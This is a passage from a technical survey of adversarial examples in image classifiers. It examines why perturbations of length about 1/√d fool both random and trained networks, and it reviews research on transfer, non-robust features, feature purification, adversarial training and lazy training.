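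*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the distance to the boundary depends on the training method. The study searched for the nearest boundary to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images in two ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. It did not test untrained networks, so the table adds a rough comparison using ten random linear scores, applied to brightness values with a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

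| ℓ2 length of perturbation | Flipped: ten random linear scores (calculated) | Flipped: ordinary training | Flipped: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 46% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 98% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 100% | 28% |
| 1 | over 99% | 100% | 60% |

By this measure, the decision boundary is somewhat closer after ordinary training than it would be with random weights. But the comparison would reverse if the network first subtracted the average brightness, as many do, because that roughly halves the length of a typical CIFAR-10 input. A perturbation of length 0.1 would then flip the random network's scores about 60% of the time, more often than it flips the trained network's.

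Adversarial training increases the median distance to the decision boundary by a factor of roughly eight, far more than this uncertainty could explain. The architecture and its initial weights therefore do not determine the distance alone. Switching to a larger architecture made little difference to the ordinarily trained networks.

### Larger images

A property that holds at every image size is less likely to be a coincidence than a single matching distance. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) asked whether the dependence on d survives training. They measured the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the loss gradient, which determines roughly how much an FGSM step raises the loss.

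Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this sum grows like √d at the initial weights, as it does for a random linear function. Under mild assumptions, this holds for almost any feedforward ReLU network, whatever its layout, because the standard way of setting the initial weights compensates for the number of connections. The proof requires weights in different layers to be independent, so they used experiments to study trained networks.

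They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block, and trained a separate convolutional network at each size. The networks had the same number of parameters and very similar structures. After training, the sum still grew in proportion to √d, and networks trained on larger images were easier to fool. Accuracy did not depend on image size.

The copying makes this a strong result. A network could average each block and then classify the small image. An attacker with a given ℓ∞ budget could change each average by at most that budget, so enlarging the images would not help the attacker. The trained networks did not learn this solution, so their growing vulnerability came from the classifier and not from the images.

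Ordinary training leaves the √d growth in place, but adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on d and, when strong enough, removed it. As the adversarial training got stronger, accuracy fell only slightly until about the point where the dependence disappeared.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, during training, the loss gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images, and that the gap between the two widened with √d. They suggest that away from the training images, networks may "tend to recover initial gradient properties". If so, a random network would be a fair model of a trained one on the inputs that matter in use. Mickisch and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between training and test images in their distance to the boundary. The two findings are compatible because a loss gradient can shrink without the boundary moving. For instance,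 multiplying all the scores by ten changes no classification but makes the loss almost flat on confident, correct answers.

Enlarged images are artificial and lack the detail of real high-resolution photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank each high-resolution image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to attribute to one of ten image generators. For each network, they found the mean squared change per brightness value that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

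The change needed to cross the decision boundary fell as the images grew. Among the most robust models for each collection, it fell from the smallest image size to the largest by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures.

These figures allow a sharper test than the direction of the trend. From 64 to 400 pixels per side, d grows 39-fold. If the distance stayed at a fixed multiple of 1/√d of the input's length, the mean squared change, which goes with the square of the distance, would fall 39-fold in every network. The results for networks without any defence look like this:

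| Network | Fall in the change needed, food | Fall in the change needed, AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28-fold | 92-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 8-fold | 132-fold |
| EfficientNet | 14-fold | 8-fold |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 7-fold | 26-fold |
| Predicted by 1/√d scaling | 39-fold | 39-fold |

All eight networks became easier to fool, as the scaling predicts, but the perturbation needed to fool them shrank by between 7-fold and 132-fold. For ResNet-50, it shrank far less than predicted in one case and far more in another. The architecture and input sizes were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the images and from what the network learned about them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that high resolution hurts most when a task depends on weak cues, as attributing AI-generated pictures does. The largest reductions also ended at tiny perturbations.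 For ResNet-50 on the largest AI-generated pictures, the typical change was about 0.06 of one brightness step, less than an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked an explanation based on how the data are distributed. Theorems of this type require each class to spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. They enclosed each class in a box and found that the box's share of the space shrank at least exponentially as d grew. For classes this concentrated, one well-known lower bound on the attacker's chance of success drops below zero, so it is uninformative. The networks still became easier to fool. The study included no untrained networks for comparison, and it does not establish whether high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the networks themselves are responsible.

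### One scaling, several causes

De Palma and colleagues observe that their lower bound for random networks matches an upper bound from the theorems about evenly spread data, and they call 1/√d the universal scaling of adversarial perturbations. But the lower bound comes from the weights in random networks, while the upper bound comes from the spread of the inputs.

The same scaling can also arise without random weights or a badly chosen classifier. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) drew each class's inputs from a ball of radius 1, with the centres of the two balls a short distance 2ε apart. The balls overlap almost entirely. The classifier is the flat surface halfway between the centres, which is the best choice for this data.

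This classifier is very accurate in high dimensions because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Each class is therefore very thin along the line between the two centres, and the two classes barely overlap. With d = 3,072, ε = 0.05 and points spread evenly through each ball, the theorems of Sutton and colleagues guarantee that the classifier is at least 98.9% accurate and that a perturbation of length 0.1 can fool it on at least 98.9% of inputs. Random noise ten times as long raises the error rate only to about 2.5%.

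Each class is about 1/√d thick along that line. For 99% accuracy, the centres need to be only a few times 1/√d apart, which puts a typical input about 2.3/√d from the boundary. The input has a length of about 1. This optimal classifier therefore has the same ratio of boundary distance to input length as a random network, up to a constant, and the same contrast between attacks and noise.

An experimenter who finds a distance of about 1/√d in a trained network therefore cannot tell what caused it. The weights might have kept the scale of their initial values, the classes might lie close together, or training might have pushed the boundary towards the images. More than one of these could be true of the same network. Finding the same scaling in an untrained network does not identify the cause in the trained one, since each mechanism would produce that scaling on its own.

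The scaling also doesn't determine the constant factor, which often decides whether an attack succeeds. Paiton and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks with the same input dimension. A perturbation of length 0.5 is enough to fool the ordinary network on every image, but it fools the adversarially trained one on only 28% of images.

Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. Copying pixels changes d without changing what the picture shows, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could rule out the data as the source of the growth they measured. Adversarial training changes the weights but keeps the architecture and the original images the same.

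The shape of the boundary offers another test. Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 directions. If a network's ten class scores were linear in the input, this search would end after at most nine directions, because a move perpendicular to all nine would leave the differences between the scores unchanged. In the ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the search found 50 directions for every image, and a perturbation of length 0.25 in the tenth direction still changed the class of 89% of the images. A wide random network is nearly linear over short distances, so the search should run out of nearby boundaries much sooner there. Running it on untrained copies of ResNet-50 would test this.

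## Do trained networks fail for the same reason as random ones?

Trained and random networks fail partly for the same reason. Both are close to linear over short distances, so many tiny changes to an input made of thousands of numbers can add up to a large change in the output. But the direction in which a network is vulnerable comes from the random weights in an untrained network and largely from the training data in a trained one. Training can start to shift that direction at the first step.

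### The case for a shared cause

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being nearly linear, whereas the usual explanations in 2014 were extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Engineers favour components such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but in such networks small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a random linear function.

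This argument applies to trained weights as well as random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which applies a threshold to a linear score, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits after an FGSM step of 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. A step this large is visible, but people can still read the digits. On all ten digits, a trained maxout network, which is a deep network with piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% after the same step.

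As a digit moved steadily along the FGSM direction, the maxout network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. The attack also made an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point, misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

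Bubeck and colleagues proved that wide random networks are nearly linear over the same kind of short distance, so near-linearity can explain why both random and trained networks fail. This shared explanation does not extend to transfer, where a perturbation computed on one network also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that transfer is common between trained networks because they all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and therefore end up with similar weights.

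"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by giving a linear classifier and an RBF network perturbed digits that had fooled a maxout network. When the linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The paper also averaged the answers of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. Perturbations computed on one of the twelve gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, nearly as high as the 91.1% from perturbations computed on all twelve.

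Independent random networks do not behave like this, because their attack directions are unrelated. The linearity hypothesis thus combines the claim that small changes add up in a nearly linear function with the claim that training gives different networks similar weights. Only the first claim applies to random networks.

Even the first claim is incomplete for larger trained networks. Paiton and colleagues examined an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and found nearby decision boundaries in more directions than would be possible if its scores were linear.

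### The attack direction after one training step

In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular, so two untrained networks have nearly perpendicular attack directions for the same image. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) measured how long these directions stay nearly perpendicular once training starts.

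The main experiment used two deep, fully connected networks that started with independent random weights. Both learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, but they received the batches of 128 images in different orders. After every training step, BenShmuel computed each network's attack direction for the same 100 test images and averaged the angle between the two directions.

The angle between the two networks' attack directions fell from nearly 90 degrees before training to below 40 after one step. Both networks still had 50% accuracy, no better than chance, and one began to improve only at step 3 and the other at step 10. At an angle of 40 degrees, a short move along one network's attack direction changes the other network's score 77% as much as an equally long move along that other network's own attack direction. For two random networks, the figure is about 2%.

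Some pairs of directions were nearly opposite, and BenShmuel subtracted angles above 90 degrees from 180, so 140 degrees was reported as 40. A reported angle of 40 degrees means that two networks are sensitive along nearly the same line, but a perturbation that fools one might make the other more confident in its original answer. The experiment did not measure how often attacks succeeded.

The effect also depends on the size of the first step, and therefore on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. These networks used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size. On the first step, that estimate is based only on the current gradient, so nearly every weight moves up or down by the full learning rate, here 0.01. Under the standard recipe, a first-layer weight for a CIFAR-10 image starts at about 0.018 in size, so the first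 step moves it by more than half that amount.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is usually much smaller than 1. BenShmuel found the same effect with SGD, but it was weaker and needed a higher learning rate.

The SGD experiments also suggest where the shared direction comes from. BenShmuel trained pairs of networks for one step, each on a batch of 30 images that the other did not see, and compared the changes to the weight vectors of the first-layer neurons. On average, these changes were 73 to 76 degrees apart, both within a network and between the two networks, compared with about 89 degrees for unrelated changes.

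A likely explanation is that each training step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and photographs resemble one another far more than random vectors do. The changes to different neurons therefore share a component that can add up across the layer, while the initial random weights mostly cancel.

At 50% accuracy the networks have not learned to tell cats from dogs, so the shared direction does not depend on that ability. BenShmuel expects it to appear even when the data contain nothing to learn. The shared direction also appeared in convolutional networks, including a pair that learned to tell goldfish from white sharks in larger photographs.

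The early alignment may have lasting effects. BenShmuel trained two pairs of convolutional networks on airplanes and automobiles, one pair with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with 0.0001. Both pairs reached about the same accuracy, but the angles between their attack directions were very different at the end of training. BenShmuel suspects that the strong early alignment persisted. But the learning rate also affects every later step, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the first few steps.

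So in a toy demonstration, the length of a perturbation found on an untrained network may be informative about the trained version, but its direction may no longer apply after even one step of Adam.

### Perturbations that carry information about the classes

During training, networks learn patterns that help them classify. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations exploit these patterns. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image x. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f tends to agree with the label y. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that agreement.

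Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network that uses ears or a tail to recognize an animal will just as readily use a faint pattern that people cannot see. An attacker can then change that pattern without changing the ears.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They took an image of a dog, for example, and picked another class, such as "cat". They added a small perturbation that made an ordinarily trained network classify the image as a cat, and labeled the result "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on unperturbed images with correct labels.

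The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The new labels in this version were random, so the visible content of the images gave almost no information about them. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing about real cats from them.

A stricter version assigned the labels by a fixed rule, for example by giving every dog the label of the next class on the list. The visible content predicted the new labels perfectly, so a network that relied on it would choose the wrong class on ordinary test images and do worse than guessing. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

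Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They also tried perturbations designed to fool one network without changing other networks' answers.

| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues, ImageNet subset | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
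| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Perturbations specific to one network, random new labels | not tested | not tested | 11.3% |
| Perturbations specific to one network, labels by a fixed rule | not tested | not tested | 7.8% |

The percentages are accuracies on ordinary test images. The replication matches the original closely for random labels and is about ten points lower for the fixed rule, though still far above chance. Accuracy in the last two rows is near chance, so the new network learned almost nothing about the classes from perturbations that fool only one network.

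An untrained network could not produce informative perturbations. Its weights contain no information about which images are cats, so a perturbation that moves its output towards "cat" contains none either.

Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain transfer. Networks that learn from similar data will find similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features should fool all of them. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations computed on the ResNet-50.

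Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial perturbations that do not work through useful features, and they tried to count them. For each attacked network, they trained four more of the same design from different random starts. They measured how much a successful perturbation changed the average answer of these four, relative to the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near zero means that the perturbation exploits a peculiarity of the attacked network's weights.

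The smallest successful perturbations are often specific to one network, but those at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 nearly always affect other networks too. At a budget of 1/255, 51.4% of successful perturbations moved the other networks by less than 5% of the usual difference. That share fell to 32.3% at 3/255 and 0.1% at 8/255.

Adversarial bugs are the behaviour of trained networks that most resembles the flips in random ones, because the perturbation works for only one draw of the weights. But the two may have different causes. Crawford and colleagues found that the loss curves sharply around these perturbed images, whereas wide random networks are nearly linear over short distances. They also found far fewer bugs after sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The method did not increase the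 size of the perturbation needed to change the shared features.

Transfer to the other four networks is imperfect evidence that a perturbation uses predictive features, because BenShmuel's networks aligned before they had learned any. The experiments with new labels are stronger evidence, because a new network had to learn something true about ordinary images from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues go further and argue that the problem comes from the data rather than from a particular training method. They used an adversarially trained network to build images that should contain only the patterns such a network relies on. To make each one, they adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a target image. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had some robustness.

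The replication weakens this argument. At a budget of 3/255, Crawford and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 42.2% for a network trained on images meant to exclude non-robust features, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original images. But at 8/255, the first network's robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful perturbations at 8/255 also changed the answers of other networks trained in the same way, so bugs do not explain the gap. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had still learned non-robust features through ordinary training. If so, the training process is part of the cause.

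### How ordinary training adds a weakness to every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove how this can happen in a network with one hidden layer. Each input in their model combines a few items from a large dictionary, much as a photograph contains a few objects out of all possible ones:

x = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_d M_d + noise

The M's are d perpendicular directions, which serve as the true features. Only about k of the coefficients z are nonzero in any one input, and k is much smaller than d. The correct label is the sign of w₁\*z₁ + … + w_d\*z_d, where all the w\* are of similar size, so every feature counts about equally. Training then goes as follows:

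1. Each neuron starts with random weights. By luck, some neurons point slightly more towards one feature than towards any other.
2. Gradient descent amplifies this small lead. The neuron turns towards its feature, say Mⱼ, while the network's accuracy is still around 50%.
3. The loss starts to fall and the network becomes accurate. Every gradient step also adds a little of the direction w₁\*M₁ + … + w_d\*M_d to the neuron, because on average this direction agrees with the label.
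4. The neuron ends up as its own feature Mⱼ plus a small amount of all the others, each with a strength of about k/d relative to Mⱼ. Allen-Zhu and Li call this addition a dense mixture.

With d = 3,072 and k = 18, and ignoring constants, each of the other features enters at about 0.6% of the main feature's strength. This hardly affects accuracy on ordinary inputs, because an input contains only about 18 of the 3,072 features and so barely overlaps with the mixture. For the same reason, minimizing the training loss doesn't remove the mixture.

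An attacker can add a little of every feature at once, which no ordinary input does. Per unit of length, the mixture responds about √d times as strongly to this perturbation as to an ordinary input, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 3,072, that is a factor of about 55. A random linear function responds more strongly to a gradient step than to random noise by the same factor, so ordinary inputs affect the mixture much as noise affects the linear function.

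The theorem rules out several other explanations. Overfitting is not the cause, because the trained network remains fragile even with unlimited training data. The harmful direction depends on the dictionary and the labelling rule, not on the initial weights, so the same perturbation fools independently trained networks. Allen-Zhu and Li add that ordinary training would add the mixtures even if it started from neurons that matched the pure features exactly, so the weakness can appear without a random start.

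This model has a robust solution that relies on strong nonlinearity. The classifier sets to zero every feature too weak to be really present, so adding a small amount of every feature doesn't help an attacker. For inputs of length about 1, it withstands perturbations much shorter than 1/√k, while perturbations of about 1/√d are enough to fool any linear classifier. With the same d and k as above, 1/√k is about 0.24 and 1/√d is about 0.018. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable, but for a network that has learned real features.

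The theorem proves only that perturbations a little shorter than 1/√k fool the ordinarily trained network. When d is large, these are much longer than 1/√d, the distance typical of random networks. The trained network is therefore fragile compared with the best possible classifier for this data, but it might still be more robust than a random network.

Real images do not come from such a dictionary, so Allen-Zhu and Li also examined trained networks. They compared the weight vectors of individual neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two image classifiers, at different stages of training on CIFAR-10. Their measure was the absolute cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. They summarise the pattern with rough thresholds that hold for most neurons:

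| Weight vectors compared | Absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Initial and after ordinary training | at most about 0.2 |
| Initial and after adversarial training | at most about 0.2 |
| After ordinary training and after further adversarial training | at least about 0.8 |
| Two different neurons | at most about 0.2 |

A cosine of 0.2 between a neuron's initial and trained weights means the initial direction accounts for only 4% of the trained vector's squared length, so little of the random start remains visible in a typical neuron of these networks. By contrast, adversarial training after ordinary training left the neurons pointing in roughly the same directions, even though it raised the ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training mostly removes a small harmful part from features the network already has, a process they call feature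 purification.

At the threshold cosine of 0.8, 36% of the squared length lies in other directions, so "small" is a generous description. The result also depends on when training stops. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped adversarial training as soon as the accuracies reached their target, because neurons can change a lot, or even swap roles, with much longer training.

A related test used as few features as possible from an adversarially trained network to rebuild perturbations. Perturbations against ordinarily trained networks needed more features than those against adversarially trained ones, as expected if dense mixtures of features were the weak point.

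### Robust networks that training does not find

Dense mixtures form while a network learns real features. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient methods can also produce fragile networks when there is no pattern to learn. They studied networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, trained on examples that all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random vectors would be.

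A network can classify such a training set robustly with one neuron per example. Each neuron's weights point in the direction of its example, and a negative bias keeps the neuron off for all the others. If the examples are nearly perpendicular, changing the classification of any one takes a perturbation at least about a quarter of that example's length.

Training does not lead there because of how it treats the size of the weights. Once a network classifies every example correctly, the usual losses still fall if the scores grow, so the weights keep growing without limit. What settles down is their direction. Earlier theorems show that, for this kind of network, the direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

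minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Training tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. With a hidden layer, it can instead put the boundary close to them, as Vardi and colleagues show in one case.

Take d examples, each with the value √d in one position and zeros everywhere else, half of them in each class. In the robust network, each example xⱼ has a neuron with weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. In a second network, the neuron has weights xⱼ/d and no bias. Both networks give every example a score of exactly 1 or −1, but the second has smaller weights, so it does better on the minimisation problem.

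Without the negative biases, however, every example lies exactly at the switching point of all the other neurons. An attacker can add 4/√d to a positive-class example in each of the d/2 positions that belong to the negative class. This switches on d/2 neurons, each of which lowers the score slightly, and together they lower it from 1 to −1.

The perturbation has length 2√2 in any dimension. At d = 3,072, this is 5% of the input's length, and half the perturbation is enough to reach the decision boundary. In the robust network, flipping the output requires a perturbation at least 50% as long as the input.

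Perturbations of similar size can work by different mechanisms. In this example, the perturbation works by switching on half of the neurons at once. A random network with the same input dimension has its boundary at a similar distance, but a step across it switches fewer than 1% of the neurons.

The general theorem covers every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width and initial weights. One direction works for all the training examples:

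z = η · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ)

Here η > 0 sets the length of z, and the sum adds the positive examples and subtracts the negative ones. Subtracting z from a positive example, or adding it to a negative one, flips the output. If both classes make up a fair share of the m examples, z has length of order √(d/m).

A random ReLU network also has a single attack direction that works on nearly every input, and that direction is a signed sum of the network's own weight vectors. For the trained networks here, the direction is a signed sum of training examples, so it is the same for every network that gradient descent might reach from that training set. An attack on one of these networks therefore transfers to the others.

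The theorem applies only to small training sets. It requires the number of examples, m, to satisfy m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two examples. With d = 3,072, this allows 1,024 perpendicular examples but only about eight random ones. A corollary allows larger sets if few enough examples have a score of exactly 1 or −1, the smallest magnitude the constraint permits.

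In experiments, the effect held well beyond what the theorem covers. Vardi and colleagues drew random inputs with up to 1,000 dimensions, gave them random labels, and trained networks on as many as d^1.5 examples, about 31,600 for d = 1,000. They measured how far the inputs had to move along z to flip every example whose score was within 10% of the smallest. In every case, these examples made up at least 92% of the training set and the distance was well below √d. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

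Because the labels were random, these networks had no useful features to learn, robust or non-robust. Fragility therefore does not require non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Gradient descent can make a network fragile even when the network only memorises its examples.

The theorem covers only the training examples, which limits what its comparison with a robust network shows. The robust network in the proof stores each example in its own neuron. A new random input would typically switch on none of these neurons, so the network would output zero. This construction shows that a network can be robust on the training examples, but not that it can be robust and also classify new inputs. Evidence about new inputs has to come from networks that were trained to be robust.

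### The same random start can lead to a robust network

Goodfellow and colleagues were among the first to train on perturbed inputs at scale. They computed fresh FGSM perturbations throughout training and gave the clean and perturbed digits equal weight in the loss. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, their maxout network's error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Training on random noise of comparable size was not an effective substitute, because such noise almost never points in the weak direction. Networks trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% under attack. When the noise was drawn uniformly from the range between −ε and ε, the rate was 90.4%.

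Allen-Zhu and Li offer a comparison that bears directly on the role of the random start. They trained the same design, ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from random weights | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 71.6% | 45.7% |
| Adversarial, from ordinarily trained weights | 73.7% | 46.0% |

The first two networks had the same architecture, images and kind of random start, but one ended with no robustness at this budget and the other resisted the attack on nearly half of the test images. The sensitivity of the initial network therefore does not determine how robust the trained network will be. A fragile starting point also does no lasting harm, since adversarial training reached about the same robust accuracy from ordinarily trained weights as from random ones.

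This suggests that random initial weights are not sufficient to make a trained network fragile. The argument that pure features pick up dense mixtures during ordinary training suggests that they are not necessary either, but this second conclusion is less certain because the argument rests on one simplified model of the data.

Better methods have raised robust accuracy at this budget to about 75%, which the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's VanillaBench reached. But robustness falls quickly beyond the training budget. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 61.6% at 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. Even these figures may overstate its robustness, because the attack aimed at one chosen wrong class per image, which is harder than reaching any wrong class.

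Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too, as in the ResNet-34 comparison. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use dense mixtures to explain part of this drop. Suppose two features can identify a class and some images show only one of them. A network that has learned the first feature and starts on the second also picks up a new dense mixture, which adversarial training has not yet removed. Under attack, this mixture can raise the loss on images the network already handled well by more than the second feature lowers it on the others. The network then fails to learn the second feature and misclassifies clean images that show only that feature. Zhou and Pei illustrate the condition with assumed values, so their calculation shows that the effect is possible but not how much it lowers accuracy in practice.

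## When does a proof about the initial weights cover a trained network?

A proof about random weights can carry over to a trained network if training hardly moves the weights. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and some very wide networks train this way. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that one short gradient step on the input still flips the output of such networks. Most practical networks move too far from their initial weights for the proof to apply.

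### Training that barely moves the weights

Let f(x; θ) be the score that a network with weights θ gives to an input x, and let θ₀ be the initial weights. As long as θ stays close to θ₀, a linear approximation describes the score well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here is with respect to the weights, not the input, and gives how strongly the score at x responds to a small change in each weight. The right-hand side is linear in θ, so training it is as simple as fitting a linear model, although it is still nonlinear in x.

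A wide network can learn without moving any neuron far. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, a factor of 1/√m in front of the sum, and inputs of length 1. If each neuron's weight vector moves by C/√m in a helpful direction, each neuron's output changes by up to C/√m. The m changes total at most C√m, which the factor of 1/√m reduces to C. The score can therefore change enough to fit a label of +1 or −1, even though each neuron's movement shrinks towards zero as m grows.

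*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) defines the lazy regime as training in which the hidden layers' responses to inputs hardly change. In the opposite, rich regime, a network learns new features suited to its task.

The linear approximation leads to a function called the neural tangent kernel, written T here:

T(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · ∇_θ f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the score at x. For a linear function w·x, it is x·x′. For the ReLU network above, if training changes only the hidden layer, it is x·x′ multiplied by the share of neurons that both inputs activate. With infinitely many neurons, the individual random weights average out, so that share depends only on the angle between the inputs. It is a half at 0 degrees, a third at 60 and a quarter at 90.

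In this infinitely wide limit, with a squared loss and very small training steps, the kernel stays constant and a formula gives the fully trained network:

f(x) = f₀(x) + T(x, X) · T(X, X)⁻¹ · (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the initial network, X is the set of training inputs and Y contains their labels. T(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and T(X, X) is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The trained network is thus the initial random function plus a correction computed from the training data, and either part can make the network easy to fool.

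### One gradient step still works after lazy training

Wang and colleagues study a network with one hidden ReLU layer and inputs of length 1. The initial weights have variance 1, so each neuron's weight vector has length about √d. They define the lazy regime as the set of networks in which every weight vector lies within C/√m of its initial value, for some constant C. They prove that, for any input fixed before the initial weights are drawn, with high probability a gradient step of length on the order of 1/√d changes the sign of the score for every network in this set.

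The theorem holds for all weights in the set at once, so the trained weights can depend on the data, and Wang and colleagues don't have to work out which weights training will produce. The theorem applies to any labels and any training algorithm, including adversarial training, provided the final weights are still in the set.

If the scores at x and at a nearby x′ have opposite signs, one of the two answers must disagree with the label of x, so each flip counts toward the robust error. Wang and colleagues conclude that every network in the lazy regime has a robust error of at least 90%. This holds with high probability for any distribution of inputs of length 1 and a budget of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Such a network can still have a very low error on clean inputs.

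Wang and colleagues remark that the earlier theorems on random networks "fail to explain why adversarial examples exist" for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their own proof reuses the one-step argument for random networks, but each bound now has to hold throughout the set:

- The score changes by at most C when the weights move.
- At most of the order of √m neurons switch on or off. With m = 10,000 and C = 1, that is about 2% of them, with probability at least 95%. The input gradient therefore keeps a length of at least √d/4.
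- The gradient changes little along the attacker's step.

The theorem also limits the width, where C₄ is another constant:

d^2.4 ≤ m ≤ C₄ · exp(d^0.24)

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the lower limit is about 234 million neurons and the upper limit is about 960 × C₄. If C₄ is 1, a width can satisfy both limits only once d reaches about 3 million, roughly the number of brightness values in a one-megapixel colour photograph. The network would then need more than 3 quadrillion neurons. Wang and colleagues leave C₄ unspecified, and a larger value would allow smaller inputs. The calculation therefore shows only that the theorem is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as d grows and guarantees nothing about a network of a given size.

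The evidence for ordinary sizes comes from their experiments on networks with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 neurons, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 25 to 784 pixels. Training stopped if any neuron had moved by more than C/√m, with C between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped the output, relative to the input's length, shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√d. Only 4 of the 21 combinations of width and image size meet the theorem's lower limit on m, so the scaling held well outside its conditions.

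Wang and colleagues also trained networks adversarially. After each training step, if a neuron had moved too far from its initial weights, they moved it back to the permitted distance. With 1,000 neurons and C = 10, robust accuracy dropped sharply at a perturbation length of about 5/√d and was zero just above it. For 784 pixels, this length is 18% of the input's length, about seven times the median distance for a random linear function. The perturbation length still scaled as 1/√d under lazy training, but the constant was much larger.

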